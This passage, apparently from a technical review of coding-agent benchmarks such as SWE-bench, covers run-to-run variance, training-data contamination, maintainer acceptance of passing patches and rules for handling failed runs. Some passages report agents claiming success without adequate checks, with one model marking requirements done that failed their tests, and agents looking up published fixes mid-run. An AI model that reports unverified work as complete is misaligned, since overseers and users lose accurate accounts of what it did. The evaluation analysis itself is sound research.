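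*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analyzes an older collection of runs by two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had tried 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and run-to-run variation accounted for 42%. Another 4.6% came from models doing better or worse on particular issues than their general ability predicts.

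The 42% is a share of statistical variation, so it does not mean that bad luck caused 42% of failures. An issue that a model solves half the time adds the most run-to-run variation, and one that it always fails adds none, however many failures it produces. The figure also combines the effects of poor decisions by the model with those of temporary faults in the container or harness. Both models are old and the issues are not from Verified, so the shares may differ for current agents. However, the mixed results of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B show that newer models still vary a lot between runs.

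Shi and Assunção studied more recent models but had only one run per issue from each. They examined 3,492 runs on Verified by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in mini-SWE-agent. Of the 994 failures, 448 (45%) were on 64 issues that none of the seven solved. In the Rasch model, an issue is difficult if few attempts pass, whether because the problem is hard or because the test is unfair. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that many of the issues no agent solves have unfair tests.

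Most of the 64 issues can be solved. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 issues in all of Verified, so it must have solved at least 49 of the 64. Chance may also explain some of the other models' failures. If seven models each have a 10% chance of solving an issue, there is a 48% chance that all of them fail it on a single try.

Chance can also make a weaker model appear to have special strengths. When only one of two models solved an issue, it was the one with the lower overall score in 24.6% of cases. Shi and Assunção simulated models with no special strengths and found that chance alone could produce about as many of these upsets. In the repeated Llama runs, upsets recurred more often than chance would predict on only about 15 of the 522 issues.

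### Average success and success in any of k tries

An evaluator who runs each task several times can report at least three different scores. The average success rate, often written pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes, while pass^k requires all k to pass.

Shi and Assunção show with a toy example how misleading a second attempt can be. Model A solves every issue with a probability of 70%, and model B with a probability of 60%. If an evaluator runs both and counts a success by either, the score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%. This might suggest that B has strengths A lacks, yet A is the better choice on every issue. Running A twice gives

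1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

A has not gotten better at fixing bugs, and its average is still 70%. If both attempts had to pass, its score would be 49%.

Real gains are usually smaller because some issues are much harder than others. The two Django tasks from the start of this section have an average success rate of 50%. If we pick two of each task's ten attempts at random, the average chance that at least one succeeds is 60%, and the average chance that both succeed is 40%. If every attempt at both tasks had a 50% chance of success, these chances would be 75% and 25%.

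The table gives results from real agents. For the two ExpertCrowd rows, a success is a run with full credit.

| Agent and benchmark | Tries | Average | Any try | All tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | 6 | 17.9% | 32.7% | Not reported |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
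| Claude Opus 5.5, ExpertCrowd | 5 | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExpertCrowd | 5 | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 had more ExpertCrowd tasks that it solved at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had more that it solved on every attempt. Snorkel (2026) now reports all three rates on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard, from three attempts per task. Comparing one model's best-of-five score with another's average would be meaningless. Rerunning only the failed tasks also moves the score from the average towards the any-try rate.

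A high any-try rate is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. The benchmark does this with hidden tests, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. Other checks can sometimes identify a good attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Discarding runs that broke the rules and using a separate set of flights to pick the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than a single attempt. But three runs of each pairing were too few to rank the pairings, because such comparisons put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

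## Passes that come from memory, and work that a pass does not test

Successful runs need checking too. An agent may pass because the human fix was in its model's training data, and the project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes. Most SWE-bench tasks are also short, so even a pass with neither problem tests only part of a software engineer's job.

### Fixes that models saw in training

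In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. The training data of current models very likely includes later versions of these projects, which contain the fixes.

OpenAI looked for signs of this in its 2026 audit. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. It had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach between turns and write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the reply added. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

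All three models reproduced fixes or task texts for some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username validator task from the first section. It recited details of the issue and the change from `$` to `\Z`, including the correct line numbers. Memory is the only likely explanation.
- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence about a Django login function. It named the right class and method and wrote the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition in the wrong place. The gold patch first checks whether the user supplied a different identifier, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version skips that step and would reject such logins.
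- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy. These are lines that the gold patch deletes, so an agent working on the task would have them in front of it anyway. The example shows that the model knew Astropy's source code, which is weaker evidence than knowing the fix.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI's example is the Django task that requires the `edit_only` parameter. Agents have also found published fixes during a run, either in the project's later history or on the web. This can raise a score even when the model has not memorized the fix.

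### How many points memory adds

OpenAI's test proves that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that recites a fix after persistent questioning may not recall it during an ordinary run. Recall may also make no difference, as in the validator task, where the issue already proposes `\Z`. But a model that can't recite a fix may still benefit from training data about the project's later development.

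The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of Verified, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them only through memory, memory added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, because a model can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires, or larger, because memory may also help on ordinary tasks.

A better estimate would come from comparing a model's results on code it has memorised with its results on similar code it has not. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) made this comparison on a newer benchmark, also drawn from public Python projects. Three Claude models reproduced 14–19% of the sampled code changes almost word for word. None did measurably better on the projects it had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect.

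Brand and Denain mention that, on a version of SWE-bench with images, a model did better on issues that appeared after its training data ended, which is the opposite of what contamination would cause. However, the sample was small and those issues may have been easier.

OpenAI concluded that higher Verified scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability. That conclusion goes further than its evidence, which shows that models had been exposed to the benchmark but not how much of the rise in scores came from exposure rather than from better models. OpenAI had clearer support for its recommendation at the time to use SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of exposure on Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

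### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch that passes without help from memory may still not be good enough to merge. In a March 2026 study, METR measured how often this happens by having four active maintainers review 296 AI patches for 95 Verified issues. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader. The other 31 are probably the failed patches from METR's side check on false negatives.

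The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, as they would on GitHub. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents had not been told to write any.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the human fixes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR used this figure as the baseline:

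adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted AI patch / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers would accept a model's patch on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. Patches that failed the grader counted as rejected.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). The gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

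METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Across that range, the published averages imply a gap of about 16 to 29 points, so the gap could be smaller or larger than reported but would not disappear.

When maintainers rejected a patch, they gave one of three main reasons:

1. It did not resolve the issue, or it contained bugs.
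2. It broke other code.
3. Its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The first two reasons cover wrong patches that the tests accepted, while the third covers clumsy patches, which can still fix the bug. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their basic function. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

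Some of these rejections were over more than small details. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their pass rates.

The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so a strict reviewer could account for part of that difference.

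METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each agent submitted its patch once and could not revise it after a review, as human developers normally can. The human fixes had an advantage because they were the versions the projects finally merged. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human fixes. All the AI patches came from one harness, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems.

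An earlier METR study suggests how much work such patches need. Researchers reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for two other projects. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. The researchers estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each. They counted missing tests and documentation as faults, so their standard was stricter in this respect.

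Newer models still show a gap between passing the tests and writing a patch that suits the project. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a tasteful solve rate of 39.3%, while GPT-6 Astra has rates of 60.0% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's basic solves therefore fail the extra requirements for a tasteful solve. The tasks and judging differ from METR's, so these figures can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

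### Small bug fixes in familiar projects

About 90% of the Verified tasks would take less than an hour for an experienced engineer who already knows the code. Brand and Denain based this figure on estimates that reviewers made when OpenAI created the benchmark.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
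| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | – |

The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers complete four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the table, and the engineers may not have known the projects well.

The tasks are also similar in kind. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). This is partly because keeping only changes that came with tests favoured small, isolated bugs, and screening out unclear issues removed requests that a developer would have to clarify first.

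Some issues suggest a solution. Aleithan and colleagues regard this as a leak that makes the benchmark too easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because good bug reports often include a suggested fix and many projects ask for one. In their view, such tasks are realistic, though a pass on one is weaker evidence that the agent can diagnose a bug by itself.

Developers ask agents for more than bug fixes. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from engineers using agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In those sessions, people also asked agents to explain code, plan work, review changes and run programs, and they often switched between these tasks.

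Newer benchmarks cover some of the work that SWE-bench does not test. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) describes 284 tasks on answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests changes that have to be made in several repositories at once. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of the 171 tasks, and the most common fault was that the changes in different repositories did not fit together.

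### Twenty requests in a row

A SWE-bench task starts from code that human developers wrote and merged, but in practice an agent's next job may start from its own earlier changes. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, built BOBA-Bench to test agents in that situation. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and continues from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never learns the results. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the chain's tests that still apply.

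On average, ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. The two figures measure different things, since a chain contains 20 requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each request, independently of the others, would get all 20 right in only 36% of chains:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

This is close to the 39% of chains in which the agents missed no request and broke no earlier test. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired a fault before the end of the chain. So the length of the chains is enough to explain the drop, even if the agents were equally skilled on every request.

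The chains also show that an unnoticed mistake makes later work more likely to fail. Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same requests starting either from their own earlier work, which contained an undetected mistake, or from the developers' code. Their failure rate was 9 to 19 points higher when they started from the mistake. When their earlier code had passed its tests, they did only one point worse on average than when they started from the developers' code.

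Agents had trouble finding such mistakes themselves. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling them only that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to make repairs, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. METR's agents received no such feedback, so some of their rejected patches might also have been easy to improve.

BOBA-Bench's harness is unlikely to have caused these results. The main runs used mini-SWE-agent, but four of the models did not complete more chains when run in Codex CLI, OpenHands or Pi, and they failed at largely the same requests. Starting a new conversation for each request may still have hurt performance, because the agent lost its memory of earlier decisions, which a developer would have remembered.

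Faulty grading is harder to rule out. The developers' patches pass all the hidden tests, but as on SWE-bench, those tests may still demand more than the request states. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and other models checked them, without human review. In a trial, two models solved 78% of the requests between them. The builders examined the rest and either rewrote them or kept them as hard but fair.

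Even a few unfair requests could affect many chains. If 1% of requests were impossible and spread randomly, about 18% of 20-request chains would contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Results from repeated attempts limit how much unfair tests can explain. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, completed 66.7% of chains on an average attempt and 83.9% in at least one of eight attempts. Even if every chain it never completed was impossible, those chains would account for only about 16 of the 33 points it lost. Unfair tests also can't easily explain the difference between the two starting points, because both used the same requests and tests.

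Half of the projects had 424 lines of code or fewer at the start of their first chain, compared with an average of about 438,000 for SWE-bench's projects. The results therefore provide little evidence about long-term work on a large program.

Working in several steps does not always lower the score. Titov split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into steps, which roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the pass rate. Each set of steps belonged to a single task, so mistakes probably had less chance to accumulate than across 20 separate requests.

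### Assignments that need colleagues

On SWE-bench, the agent can't ask anyone what the issue means. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments comes from a different real repository and starts with a short handoff. The agent has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching workplace records, and then write the code.

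KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an article on a German IT news site, reports that the handoff is about 200 words long, the missing requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and the agent has eight hours. It also reports that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, and that an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

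| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The all-or-nothing rule could produce most of the gap between the two columns. To see whether asking questions was the obstacle, the researchers also gave two models the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed about 79% of the tests but still completed eight assignments. An agent that got each part right 79% of the time would complete only 7.5% of assignments with 11 independent parts (0.79¹¹). Assignments this large may well have that many parts.

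This experiment also makes the simulated colleagues an unlikely cause of the low completion rate, because an agent that has all the requirements doesn't depend on their answers. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real ones might answer differently.

The remaining explanations are that either the code contains mistakes or the tests demand details missing even from the full requirements. One overly strict test is enough to fail a whole assignment. Engineers could check for such tests by completing a sample of assignments from the written requirements alone, much as Dan and colleagues did with their repaired Pro tasks.

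The agent clearly caused some of the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished, so the time limit can't explain those failures. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 failed their tests, though this figure is less certain because a strict test could have rejected some correct work.

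The newest models may do better. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested general office work rather than programming, using 56 simulated workdays with 15 colleagues each. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Here too, a workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited, so all-or-nothing grading does not always lead to very low scores.

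### What a narrow benchmark can still track

A benchmark of small bug fixes can still help track progress if scores on it rise along with broader ability. METR's study offers some support for this. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person, once using the grader's results and once using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | According to the grader | According to maintainers |
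|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The newest Claude model ranks above the oldest in both columns, so the pass rate reflected a real improvement, although it greatly overstated the models' level. It was a poor guide to GPT-5, which ranked second with the grader but tied for last with maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are rough because Verified has few long tasks and some of the figures extrapolate beyond the data.

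Adjusted acceptance also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore doesn't show that progress on the tests has been faster than progress on mergeable code.

Brand and Denain argue more narrowly that very high scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Engineers could then spend more time on work that the benchmark leaves out, such as system design and new features. Contamination weakens this argument when it is applied to unfamiliar private code, but the argument does not require SWE-bench to represent the whole profession.

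A narrow test can no longer track much progress once nearly every model does well on it. The ten models in BOBA-Bench scored between 93.2% and 96.5% on single requests that started from the developers' code, but between 39.2% and 66.7% on whole chains of requests. Kimi K3 did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the single requests (95.1% versus 93.2%) but completed fewer chains (44.2% versus 53.2%).

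## How to separate faulty runs from limits of ability

A single failed run rarely shows whether the problem lay in the model, the harness, the machine or the test. Evaluators can narrow it down in six steps, which go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Grade the gold patches and a set of patches that do nothing.
2. Record how every run ended.
3. Decide, before seeing any scores, which runs are invalid and what to do with them.
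4. Repeat runs with nothing changed.
5. Change one part at a time: the model, the harness, the environment or the tests.
6. Read the failures that remain, and measure how often the readers agree.

### Patches with a known result

The Centre for Software Excellence recommends checking that all gold patches pass and all do-nothing patches fail before testing any model. If a gold patch fails, the likely cause is the task, the grader or the machine. If a do-nothing patch passes, the tests may not check for the fix, the container may already include it, or the grader may be parsing the log incorrectly.

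On SWE-bench, the do-nothing patch can't be empty, because the grader runs no tests on empty patches. Adding a harmless text file to the patch avoids this problem.

These checks cover only grading. The Centre for Software Excellence found a fault on the agent's side when it used the OpenHands harness. SWE-bench installs each project in `/testbed`, but OpenHands copied the code to `/workspace` and did not reinstall it there, so the tests never ran the agent's changes. A scripted agent that applies the gold patch through the harness would expose a fault like this.

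Neither check can reveal tests that reject other correct patches or accept half a fix.

### How each run ended

The valid completion rate shows how many runs ended properly, but not how the others went wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore separated runs that ended abnormally from runs that ended normally but left nothing the grader could judge. Across six benchmarks, DeepAgents lost nearly ten times as many runs to abnormal endings as to unusable submissions, while Codex CLI lost about the same number to each. Abnormal endings suggest possible problems with timeouts, tool calls or error recovery, while unusable submissions suggest possible problems with how the agent decides to stop or how the harness hands over the patch.

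It also helps to report what share of the planned runs received a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, calls this share evaluation coverage. In its additional experiments, coverage was 2,062 of 2,073 runs, or 99.5%. Coverage would be 470 of 500, or 94%, in the grading section's example, which had 380 resolved tasks, 90 unresolved tasks and 30 errors.

The point where a run stopped doesn't show why. If a container ran out of memory, for example, either the agent or the set-up may have caused it.

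### Rules for invalid runs

Evaluators who have already seen the scores may look harder for excuses when a favoured model fails. A written rule for reruns prevents this if it also covers passes. For example, if the rule is to repeat any run that ends abnormally, evaluators have to repeat the ones that passed too.

Existing benchmarks use quite different rules:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Treatment of broken runs |
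|---|---|---|
| *SpatialBench* (2025) | Analyse biological data | Crashes count as failures, with a label that marks them as missing |
| *HippoCamp* (2026) | Work with files on a personal computer | Evaluators rerun tool failures, empty or unreadable answers, and hard timeouts |
| *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) | Solve problems in electrical engineering | Evaluators rerun only infrastructure failures and report scores with and without the reruns |
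| *InfraBench* (2026) | Operate and repair computer systems | Evaluators rerun set-up failures but score everything after the agent starts |

The *SpatialBench* rule is simple, but it counts the evaluator's own crashes against the agent. The *HippoCamp* rule, which retries empty answers, is too generous for SWE-bench. An empty answer is often the agent's own failure, so this rule would give the most extra attempts to the pairings of model and agent software that most often end without a usable patch, such as Kimi in Codex CLI.

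Under the rule in *InfraBench*, an agent that breaks its environment doesn't get a second attempt. If the damage prevents the checks from running, the attempt scores zero. But a network failure an hour into the run may also count against the agent.

Some cases remain debatable. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) assigned 720 runs on SWE-bench tasks and obtained 719 results. In the missing run, the model kept trying to call `grep`, a text-search command, at a planning stage that did not allow it. The study treated the result as unknown, whereas *From Evidence to Action* would count an invalid tool call as the agent's failure. As planned in advance, the study scored the run both as a failure and as a pass, which changed the estimated effect by only 0.42 percentage points.

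For SWE-bench, a workable rule would distinguish three cases:

- If the fault occurred during grading, for example because the grader's container did not start, evaluators grade the same patch again. The agent gets no new attempt.
- If the container failed before the agent's first action, or the model's provider had an outage, evaluators rerun the agent up to a fixed number of times.
- If the patch does not apply, or the agent exceeded a published limit or broke its own container, the run counts as a failure.

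### Why leaving out error runs is not neutral

Excluding the 30 errors from the example gives a pass rate of 80.9%. This assumes that the agent would have solved those 30 tasks at the same rate, or about 24 of them.

Infrastructure errors often depend on the model and the task, so leaving out crashed runs can bias the score. A model that installs large packages and runs whole test suites uses more memory, so its runs crash more often, especially on projects with demanding tests. In Anthropic's memory experiment, most of the runs that crashed under tight limits would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would have inflated the model's score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping infrastructure errors separate from the agent's failures but still counting them, because the remaining runs may not represent the intended sample if they are dropped.

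The effect can be large when many runs are missing. With about 27% missing, as in the Terminal-Bench breakdown by Buchanan and colleagues, a 60% pass rate among the remaining runs would be consistent with a rate from 44% to 71% for all runs.

Rerunning only the failures also inflates the score, because tasks the agent passed by luck are not retested. MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved an average of 62.8% of the 45 hard Verified tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, but it solved 82.2% at least once in four attempts. An evaluator who reran each failure up to three times and kept any pass would have reported 82.2%. In the example, the evaluator therefore has to keep the original results for the 90 unresolved tasks unless all 500 are rerun.

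### A range for the missing results

When evaluators can't rerun the errors, they can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. With R resolved tasks, E errors whose outcome is unknown and N tasks in total:

lowest rate = R / N

highest rate = (R + E) / N

In the example, the lowest possible pass rate is 380/500, or 76.0%, and the highest is 410/500, or 82.0%. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, uses the same method for runs that still have no score after a rerun. Known failures never count as unknown, so if the logs showed that 10 of the 30 errors were malformed patches, those 10 would be failures and the highest possible rate would fall to 400/500, or 80.0%.

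Now suppose that infrastructure faults caused all 30 errors, and that the agent solves 18 of those tasks when they are rerun under a rule fixed in advance. Its pass rate is then 398/500, or 79.6%. The agent solves a smaller share of the rerun tasks (60%) than of the others, so leaving out the errors would have overstated its score by 1.3 points.

How errors are treated can also determine which of two models appears better. Suppose the example above describes model A, and model B resolves 395 tasks, fails 100 and has only 5 errors.

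| Treatment of errors | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 76.0% | 79.0% | B |
| Leave out | 80.9% | 79.8% | A |
| Count as passes | 82.0% | 80.0% | A |
| Rerun (18 of 30 and 4 of 5 pass) | 79.6% | 79.8% | B, by one task |

Without the reruns, A's rate lies between 76.0% and 82.0% and B's between 79.0% and 80.0%. The ranges overlap, so either could have the higher rate. A trails by 4 percentage points if all of its errors are failures and all of B's are passes, and leads by 3 in the opposite case.

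A third model with 415 resolved tasks and 5 errors would score at least 83.0%, which is above A's highest possible rate, so it would be ahead of A however the missing runs turned out. The lead could still be due to chance, because the ranges cover only the missing results and the usual standard error applies as well.

In *DFAH-Bench*, for example, Khatchadourian (2026) compared ways of checking a banking agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Of the 1,080 planned runs, 47 had no known outcome. One of the two model-based systems would have had fewer successes than the other however those 47 runs had turned out, but the missing outcomes prevented the significance tests he had planned.

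### Repeating runs and changing one part

If an agent passes a task on some runs and fails on others with the same setup, it can solve the task, and the failures come from bad decisions on those runs or from temporary faults. If it fails every time, the task may be too hard for it, but a permanent fault or an unfair test would produce the same result.

The record of one run is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Shi and Assunção trained text classifiers to predict from a run's trajectory whether it would fail. Given one failed and one successful run, the classifiers picked out the failed one 62–63% of the time. A score based only on how often other models failed the same issue did so 92% of the time. Adding the trajectory to a predictor that already used this score and the model's identity produced no measurable improvement.

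Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had coding agents find and operate specialised scientific models. In 42% of their set-ups, some runs finished and others did not. They estimate that a reliable comparison between set-ups needs about five runs of each.

Two runs in each harness are too few to show that the harness affects the result. Suppose an agent fails a task five times in one harness and passes it five times in another. If the harness made no difference, all five passes would fall in the second harness by chance only once in 252 times. With two failures and two passes, the same clean split would happen once in six times.

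After the repeats, evaluators can change one part and keep the rest fixed:

| Part changed | Likely explanation if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Model | The original model could not do the task, or did not suit the harness |
| Harness | The original harness had a fault, or did not suit the model |
| Environment | The agent lacked memory, time, network access or a package |
| Tests | The old tests were too strict, or the new ones are too loose |

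Evaluators can measure the effect of a change to the tests by regrading saved patches, without running the agent again. Giving a run more memory or time can remove a fault, but it can also make the task easier, so a higher score doesn't prove that the old environment was broken.

Changing only one part can also lead to the wrong conclusion when the problem comes from how the parts work together. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao and colleagues tested three small coding models in six harnesses on 100 Verified tasks. The table shows how many tasks each of two models solved in each of two harnesses.

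| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 22 | 63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next did poorly in SWE-agent but well in OpenHands, and GLM-4.7-Flash did well in SWE-agent, so the problem was the combination of Qwen3-Coder-Next and SWE-agent. Loops, stalled work or exhausted limits caused 95% of that combination's failures. An evaluator who changed only the harness would have blamed SWE-agent, and one who changed only the model would have blamed Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each combination had only one run per task, so GLM-4.7-Flash's 9-point difference between harnesses could be chance, but a gap of 41 points is too large for that.

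### Reading the remaining failures

The table shows how the 1,100 failed runs from that experiment fell into the five ordered categories that Zhao and colleagues used.

| Category, in order | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange breakdown | A fault between model, harness and environment prevented a fix or a valid submission | 7.5% |
| No progress or out of budget | The agent stalled, repeated itself or reached a limit before finishing | 35.1% |
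| Wrong location | The patch changed none of the files in the gold patch | 11.7% |
| Insufficient validation | The agent reported success without adequate checks | 12.8% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | The patch changed a relevant file but failed the tests | 32.9% |

These figures are further evidence against the claim that harness and environment faults cause most failures. Even if the harness caused every failure in the second category, the first two categories together make up only 42.6% of failures. The true share could be higher, because a poor harness can also lead an agent to the wrong file. Zhao and colleagues had excluded tasks with known grading faults.

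The categories describe what happened but not what needs repair. If a model requests a tool that the harness can't provide, developers could train the model to use the available tools or make the harness accept the request. Evaluators who want to guide repairs should therefore record, for each failure, where the fault appeared and which part of the system could most easily have prevented it.

The two Claude models that labelled the runs agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa of 0.60 implies that they would have agreed on about 28% by chance:

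kappa = (0.71 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.60

Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two, then settled the 316 disagreements. It also rechecked 48 labels on which both had agreed, and changed one. Because all these checks used Claude models, they show that the labels are fairly consistent, but not that they are correct.

Agreement can also vary with the kind of fault. When Buchanan and colleagues had AI models look for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench, Claude Code and Codex agreed well on each task's main fault (kappa 0.80). Cheaper models agreed moderately on whether a task was faulty (0.55 to 0.77), but poorly on whether outdated packages or web services were responsible (0.21 to 0.41). The researchers therefore detected these faults by rerunning the reference solutions.

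Finding the faults that models miss requires checking their results against human judgement. The models flagged 14 of 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, as faulty. People reviewed all 34, confirmed 12 of the 14 and found faults that the models had missed, such as an incorrect reference answer. They could have overlooked these faults if they had read only the flagged tasks.

Reading a random sample of failures is often enough to estimate roughly what share comes from faulty runs. If the environment caused 5 of 50 sampled failures, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that environment faults don't cause most failures, but not to distinguish 5% from 15%. If an agent fails only 15 tasks, people can read all the failures instead of sampling.

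### What a report should disclose

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without learning that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training or that some tests enforce unstated requirements.

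Ganhotra wants each score to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. He wants developers to also report a score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He applies the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how it chose or checked the tasks.

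OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also falls short of this standard. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its finding but not the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't remove the tasks OpenAI considers broken and recalculate a model's score.

These demands mostly concern the tasks. To let readers judge the runs as well, a report on a SWE-bench score should disclose:

- the benchmark version, any tasks left out and the reasons, known faults in the tests, the checks for leaks, and the score on any cleaner subset;
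- the exact versions of the model, harness and container images, with the prompts, network access, and limits on memory, time and tokens;
- how many gold patches passed and how many do-nothing patches failed on the same machines;
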